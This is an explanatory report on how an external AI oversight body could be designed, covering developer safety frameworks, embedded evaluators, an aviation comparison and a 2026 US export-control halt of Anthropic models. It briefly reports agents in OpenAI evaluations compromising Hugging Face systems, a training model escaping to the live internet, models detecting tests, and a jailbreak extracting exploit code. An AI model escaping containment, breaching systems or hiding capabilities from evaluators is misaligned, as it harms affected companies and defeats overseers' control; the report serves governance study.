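# Designing an AI oversight body: who decides, on what evidence, with what powers and under whose review

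## What is an AI safety decision, and what must be settled before one can be made?

An AI oversight body is an institution outside an AI company with authority over whether that company may train a highly capable AI system, release it or keep it in service. An AI safety decision is a binding ruling that allows or forbids one of those steps, made because the system might seriously harm people. Regulators have long made such decisions about aircraft, medicines and banks, but the practice is still new for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, found that most AI risk management was still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. The founders of an oversight body have to start with its charter, which is the statute, contract or order that sets the body's powers and limits.

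### Frontier models

The systems in question are frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models in existence when they are built. The developer is the company that trains such a model and decides on its release. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly the units of a neural network affect one another and so how the model turns an input into an output. In the stage that uses the most computation, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then refines the model's behaviour, and engineers build the model into a system with an interface, filters and tools. The same weights can be used in a chat window or in an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement,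 so permission for one use does not settle whether to permit the other.

A charter has to say where the frontier begins, and the available definitions differ. In an early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable general models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They suggested training computation as a first filter, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which perhaps no model had reached at the time, and conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold, on the ground that the boundary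 shifts with the technology and with a system's tools and permissions. This approach probably tracks the danger better, but nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. A rule about starting a training run therefore has to rest on something a developer can estimate beforehand, such as computation or the results of the previous model.

### Five decisions, and which of them can be undone

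The five safety decisions about an AI model are whether to start training it, whether to use it inside the company once it is finished, whether to release it, whether to keep it in service, and whether to publish its weights.

A developer can stop a training run halfway and delete the weights, losing the computing time already used. Nothing has reached the outside world by then unless the model has been stolen, which Anderljung and colleagues point out can happen before any deployment. An order not to release a model is also different from an order to stop developing it. Meta's safety framework, its own published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, treats the two separately. In the version that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises, Meta withholds a model that it rates as high risk and stops developing one that it rates as critical.

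Internal use is the step that outsiders see least. Staff put the new model to work, often on the company's own software and research, before any customer has heard of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly lists, among the things still to develop, secure infrastructure that would make outside authorities aware of internal deployments above a regulatory threshold. The developer can switch an internal system off, but not take back what the system has already done. Nor does "internal" guarantee that the effects stay inside, as became plain by July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's own evaluations compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an incident recounted by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

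Release usually means hosted access, in which the weights stay on computers the developer controls and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can admit a small group first, watch for abuse, tighten the filters, or withdraw the model. Withdrawal does not fully undo the release, because while the model is available, other companies can train their own weaker models on its outputs and gain some of its capability, a technique called distillation.

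Keeping a model in service is a decision, even though it requires no action, because the system changes after launch. Customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), connect it to new tools and find ways of prompting it that its makers did not foresee. A year later, the system in use may no longer be the one that was approved. Anderljung and colleagues recommend a new risk assessment whenever significant new information about a released model's capabilities emerges.

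Publishing a model's weights is the one step that nobody can reverse. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and alter it. Hosting sites can remove their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person will have kept one. Even limited sharing can lead to public release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMa model to researchers on application, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, but opening it permanently gives up the ability to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release.

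The same framework lists the benefits of openness: outsiders can inspect a model and check its maker's claims, hospitals or ministries can run it without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it. It still concludes that tests before an open release should trigger a warning at a lower level of capability than tests before a hosted one. This conclusion carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models itself, co-wrote the framework.

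So an oversight body needs most of its power early. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends testing before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance, and ensuring that operators can take over, reduce, roll back or shut down the system. Once a model's weights are published, that last safeguard is no longer available, so any protection has to come from testing and thresholds.

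### What a decision maker has to go on

The main evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test whether a model can, for example, find and exploit flaws in real software or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. These tests can show that a model has a capability far more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Users have repeatedly found abilities that a model's developers had missed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

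If a model can do something dangerous, the next question is how well its safeguards stop people from using that capability. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round these measures, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of forbidden request. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though for some models experts needed increasing amounts of time to find them. Results since then vary widely between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reported that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models, and that two of the four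 withstood every attack it ran. Knowing that a model has safeguards is therefore of little use to a decision maker without knowing how much time or money it takes to defeat them.

### Building, checking and stopping

Stopping an AI system takes authority as well as good evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and observe that different parties now hold these, with no structure to connect them. Companies build the systems and also make decisions about them. Independent evaluators can examine systems and give warnings, while governments can regulate only within their own borders.

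The paper's definition of control requires that identifiable people and institutions be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to act when they should. Under this definition, neither a right to publish a critical report nor a right to stop a system after the damage is done counts as control.

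The paper then distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can in fact monitor the machine, constrain it or shut it down. Institutional control means that someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should be shut down. Either can exist without the other. A data centre may have a working off switch that no employee feels entitled to use, and a minister may have the legal power to halt a model whose copies are already on thousands of private machines. An oversight body supplies only institutional control and depends on engineers for technical control, as the paper acknowledges of its own proposals.

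Organisations tend to respond to questions about control with assurances, so the paper sets a four-part test for a proper answer. The answer must name the person who owns the decision, give the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so, and include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also identify a stop that someone has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or admit that neither has happened. "Our safety committee reviews every launch" fails all four parts. An invented answer that would pass is "Since 1 March our head of security, whom we name here, has been able to halt any training run. She has ruled on 40 requests and changed six of those decisions after objections. Nobody has yet used or rehearsed the halt." The paper calls an untried power to stop "a claim, not a fact", which makes the unflattering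 last sentence the most informative part of the answer.

The proposal is untested, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. It still seems sound as a filter for empty statements, but it is not enough to found an institution on. The head of security in the example could halt a run on a whim, or refuse to halt one despite overwhelming evidence, and her company would still pass. The paper leaves the rules on evidence and appeal to a later stage.

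### The four specifications

Before anyone can make a safety decision under a charter, the charter must settle who decides, what evidence a decision requires, what actions the decision maker may order, and how someone else reviews the result. The decision maker here is an identifiable person or panel whose decisions bind the developer and who is accountable for them.

Restaurant hygiene shows how the choices of decider, evidence, powers and review depend on each other. Suppose a town's duty inspector may act against a kitchen only if she finds a condition on a published list, such as meat stored above a stated temperature. She may then order a repair, close one cold store or shut the kitchen for up to three days. The owner can appeal her order to a magistrate the next morning.

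Without the inspector, everyone can still read the list on the wall and see that the thermometer is at fifteen degrees. But the cook assumes that the owner will deal with the problem, the owner assumes that the town will, and the restaurant serves dinner as usual.

An inspector without a list can shut a kitchen because a competitor complained, and the owner can't know what to repair. She can also see spoiled meat and do nothing without breaking any rule.

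Now suppose she has the list, but nobody has specified her powers. She might only be able to write a letter, which a busy owner will ignore. Or her only power might be to revoke the licence permanently, in which case she will hesitate to use it over a broken refrigerator, and the refrigerator won't get fixed.

Without a magistrate, an inspector with a faulty thermometer can close a clean kitchen, and nobody can correct the mistake. Diners are also worse off, because nobody re-examines the inspector's decision to leave a dirty kitchen open. Review has to cover refusals to act as well as orders.

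The comparison makes AI regulation look better grounded than it is, because a hygiene inspector relies on a well-understood link between temperature and bacteria, and no comparable link has been established for frontier models. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede more broadly that their own analogies come from slower fields, where people could describe most risks in advance and undo most mistakes.

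### Two ways to be wrong

Even with four carefully drafted specifications, the body will sometimes stop a safe model or allow an unsafe one. Stopping a safe model also harms people. For example, delaying a model that finds software flaws deprives the people who repair them of its help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma": early action may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive proof leaves society exposed.

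How probable danger must be to justify stopping a model depends on how much damage each possible error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm from allowing a dangerous model, and *L* the loss from stopping a safe one. On average, stopping does less damage when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, that is, when *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *L*, the body should stop the model once *p* passes 10 per cent. If *H* is 99 times *L*, 1 per cent is enough. The level of proof should therefore vary with the kind of order, because an irreversible step such as publishing weights raises *H*, and a two-week halt has a much smaller *L* than a permanent ban.

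Nobody can fill in these values for a frontier model with any confidence, and people who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about *p* and *H*. The formula is useful mainly because it exposes hidden assumptions. Someone who wants proof of danger before any halt, for example, is assuming that *H* is not much larger than *C*, or that there will be time to act later. The formula also shows that lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous models through but stops more safe ones, so reducing both errors together requires better evidence.

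An oversight body with a charter is one way to make these choices, and there have been examples of three others in 2026. Developers can judge the safety of their own models under frameworks that they write and may rewrite. A government can halt a model without having published the rules it applies. Or no one has the authority to decide, and the model keeps running because no one is responsible for stopping it.

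## What happens when developers judge their own safety?

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has the final say on whether a model is safe enough to release. Each company has published a safety framework that sets out how staff prepare the decision, who advises on it and who can overrule it. Both frameworks now contain an exception that depends on what rivals do.

### How OpenAI decides

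Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test each new frontier model for three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. In each category, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It commits to having sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

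The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior OpenAI staff. If the group concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, it also examines a report on the safeguards, and then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. He may reject the group's advice or decide without it, since under the framework the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

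The board may overrule him and "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". Its Safety and Security Committee reviews safety decisions and can demand information about them. Since October 2025 that committee's authority has also rested on commitments OpenAI made to Delaware and California. OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated public purpose, under the control of its original nonprofit, and it needed the two states' attorneys general not to object. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not for Private Gain, a campaign that had fought the plan, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained in return for not objecting.

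According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the concession lets the committee require safety measures, including halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's.

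One weakness is that the undertaking mentions halting releases but not halting training or internal use, although OpenAI's most serious incidents of 2026 happened before release. Another is that the committee had little independence at first. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an account of the settlement, reports that Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise the campaign, observed that the two boards were identical except for Kolter. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors was therefore mostly a power its own directors held over themselves. OpenAI had a year to increase the number of nonprofit directors who were not on the company's board to two.

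### How Anthropic decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy as a result. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects some of the directors.

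A Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Oddly, the two officers only have to notify the board if they accept a high risk because they think the benefits justify it.

Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version of the report omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time, and it approves the reviewer. The reviewer comments publicly within about 30 days, possibly after the board has seen the report. Once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

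### What rivals can change

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, treat this as a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations if others don't.

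Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that can largely automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the case most people worry about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case.

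Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful ones would lose their influence. The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adding that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. They also concede that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

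OpenAI's framework has had a comparable clause since April 2025. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition stops OpenAI from sinking to the rival's level, but the least careful company still determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. If ten developers adopt this clause and an eleventh ignores safety, all ten may lower their safeguards to just above the eleventh's, provided each decides that doing so adds little risk.

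The marginal-risk argument is partly sound. In the earlier case, *H*, the harm from allowing a dangerous model, is nine times *L*, the loss from stopping a safe one, and the threshold for stopping is 10 per cent. If stopping prevents only a ninth of the harm, because a rival's model would cause the rest anyway, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. But the public also loses less from the pause, because it can use the rival's model instead. If *L* falls by the same proportion as *H*, the threshold returns to 10 per cent. The developer's own loss grows, however, because its customers leave. A company that counts lost revenue as part of *L* will therefore find stronger reasons to continue than the public has.

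Anthropic states in its policy that the industry-wide recommendations would probably work best through "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide, rather than the developers themselves, whose safety arguments are adequate.

### The stops of 2026

The case for letting developers decide is that they know the most and can act fastest. Only the developer has the half-trained versions of a model, the training data and the full record of what the model did in testing. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfigured network service and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI has since built a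 control system that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. No outside authority could match these times without working inside the company.

Some developers have also shown that they are willing to stop. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. After the September breach it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave that model as an example of one that needed more time. Anthropic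 announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations.

The companies lost time and computing capacity to these stops, which makes it hard to argue that a developer will never act against its commercial interest. The stops are weaker evidence that a developer will act when it should, partly because it can have the relevant information without understanding it. In May, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the agents that later reached Hugging Face, but they understood what it meant only after an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

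Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive could have lifted any of the company's pauses on the day it began, and only his own board could have reinstated it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer held the same power. No outsider could have extended a pause that was too short or ended one that was pointless. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the new requirements. That rule is sensible, but OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged when the runs met them.

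OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, the model before the one it held back, shows how much discretion a developer has when it judges its own safety. OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused the Astra work that failed its stricter security requirements, which implies that other work continued. This was within OpenAI's rules because it had not yet classified the model. On 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, and two days later it began a release that reserved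 the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI may well have had adequate safeguards by then, but it had decided for itself when the requirement to halt applied, what would satisfy it and whether Astra did, and it was rewriting the framework during the same weeks.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether a stop would hold if competitors continued. OpenAI's stops did hold for a while, even though the industry as a whole had not paused. But the stops that have ended were short, and OpenAI could still sell GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor while the new model was on hold. None of these stops put the company in the situation for which both frameworks make exceptions, where a careless rival has an equally capable model on the market and every month of delay loses customers.

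Anthropic chose to withhold its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks. In May, Hatheway (2026) accepted in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the decision looked responsible, but objected more generally to "a safety regime that depends on which CEO is in charge". The same CEO may also decide differently next time.

### Evaluators inside the building

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same on 12 September. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'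 AI development*, 2026).

Anthropic moved first, naming the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and paying for the work. The choice was awkward because the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the developer.

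The October arrangement was much stronger. Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without permission, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may disclose what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Evaluators on a lower tier of access see less, and those on the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

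OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four research groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developer, including whether training rewarded such behaviour and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that granting access according to each project's needs falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

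In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dispute alone may make other staff less willing to speak freely.

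Capacity is limited too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

Even a team of six hundred evaluators would have no power to stop a model, because the published terms only let them inspect, ask questions and publish. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but those inspectors report to a supervisor that can issue orders to the bank, while METR reports to the public. METR's findings could still matter a great deal, because they would give a board committee that is uneasy about a launch something to rely on besides management's account. The committee would make the decision,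 though, and could ignore the report.

The accord does not fill this gap, because it only encourages companies to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and a company that ignores it breaks no law. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, so the accord may have helped produce some access. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump announced the force on 4 October, but the announcement did not make the companies' voluntary promises mandatory.

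### Boeing and delegated certification

Aviation shows what can go wrong even when a regulator can stop a product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design, but it has long lacked the staff to check every detail itself. The law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to determine, on its behalf, that parts of a design meet the rules. For the 737 MAX, the FAA relied on a unit of employees whom Boeing paid and managed, and over the course of the project it handed that unit most of the certification plans.

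The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it to act only at high speed and to move the tail surface slightly. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and allowed it to move the surface about four times as far, based on a single sensor. The Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation found in a 2020 review that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers didn't, nor did the officials who set pilot training requirements. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

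The people meant to act for the regulator had some of the missing information. The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of such representatives said they had experienced undue pressure.

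A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA then estimated that, without a correction, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the model three days after the second crash, after many other countries had already done so.

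Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf and assigns its own advisers to them, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. The agency must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a finding on a critical design feature. Congress did not end delegation, presumably because the FAA could not replace so many engineers. The reform only partly succeeded. An expert panel created by the act reported in 2024 that Boeing's structure still made it possible to retaliate against employees who act for the FAA.

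The comparison with AI is limited because delegated certification coexisted with decades of improving air safety, and the failure involved one well-understood mechanism, whereas nobody can yet specify what a safe frontier model is. Still, it suggests that access to a company's engineers isn't enough unless they must report changes, they can do so without fear, and their reports reach whoever decides. Aviation now has a statute covering these points, while the OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements rest on contracts and company policy.

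AI developers also have more freedom than Boeing had, because no regulator gave OpenAI or Anthropic the authority to judge their own models, so none can withdraw it. Boeing's authority came from the FAA, which could take it back. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and it did not begin to return part of that task until September 2025.

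## What happens when a government can halt a model without published rules?

In June 2026 the US government kept an AI model off the market for nineteen days, although Congress had never passed a law for halting AI models. The Commerce Department used export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. It acted through a private letter to Anthropic and had published no rules on which models it might stop or what would satisfy the department.

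### From the letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) blocked harmful cybersecurity requests and many ambiguous ones. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

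Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told federal officials, including the Treasury Secretary, about the findings (Gizmodo, *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*). What happened next is disputed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays an account from David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and Anthropic refused. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its public statement.

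At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it "until further notice" to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or giving any "foreign person" access to it. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

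American users were technically allowed to keep both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it could obey that evening only by switching both models off for everyone.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company later reported that every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and they covered only one technique, so they don't rule out worse weaknesses in Fable. The government published no results that would let outsiders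 check either side's claims.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The letter did not mention a jailbreak. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. These problems need different remedies. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak with a better classifier, but it would have to check who its customers were to keep out foreign spies.

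Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 listed US institutions to use Mythos 5, and included foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place". He left Fable 5 blocked and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

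He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick announced no conditions. Anthropic, however, announced a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, at the price of refusing more harmless coding requests. It also made four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
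- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the restrictions. The main announced change also doesn't match the concern in the letter well. Lutnick had acted because of who might use the models, but the change was to what Fable 5 would refuse to do, and foreigners around the world regained access to it on 1 July. The two concerns overlap, since a better classifier makes the model less useful to a foreign spy, but a developer trying to avoid another letter would not know which one to address.

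### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a previously unrestricted transaction. These letters take effect at once and without public consultation, and the government does not publish them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the bureau has used them fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

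The letter cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the bureau demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a controlled item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. These grounds supported the order only if the models were items covered by the export rules, using them counted as an export, and the risk justified a worldwide ban.

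The law firm Mayer Brown examines all three points in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rules cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, but Lutnick did not name that item. Mayer Brown accepts that publicly reported facts support the fear of foreign military use, given what the models can reportedly do in a cyberattack. But it finds no precedent for imposing a licence requirement for every foreigner because of a fear about a few countries.

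The hardest question is whether a person who types a question to a model in another country has received an export. Rozenshtein identifies three things the government might be controlling. The weights are the clearest case, but ordinary users never receive them. Controlling only the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including people the company might need to repair the safeguards. The government might instead control the model's outputs, since instructions for a cyberattack could themselves count as technology. Or it might control all remote use, as the order did in practice, though the law supports this option least clearly.

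The bureau had for years taken the opposite position on remote use. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that providing access to software over the internet is not an export when the customer receives no underlying code or technology. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the power already existed.

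The export rules also treat a "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to apply this to a chat with a model, since the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The government's best reply is that foreign competitors could use the answers for distillation. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer its source code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a conversation a release.

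Rozenshtein, Just Security and the Harvard essay agree that the government had never used export controls this way, and all three criticise how little it explained. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal authority "plausible" and thought the case would depend on whether Fable's safeguards worked. The Harvard essay, whose author could read the letter, is more sceptical of the legal basis. It rejects the theory about outputs because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and identified no dangerous output, and it finds no better basis in sanctions law. Just Security leaves the export question aside and focuses on the secrecy. It calls for Commerce to publish the threat, the steps that would remove it and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness.

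The Harvard essay has the stronger argument on remote access, mainly because the bureau's own opinions support it. But even if a company is right about the law, it still needs a court that will hear its argument.

### Who could have overruled the Secretary

A company that thinks a federal agency has acted unreasonably normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down decisions that are arbitrary or lack evidence. Congress exempted the functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act from that review and from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule.

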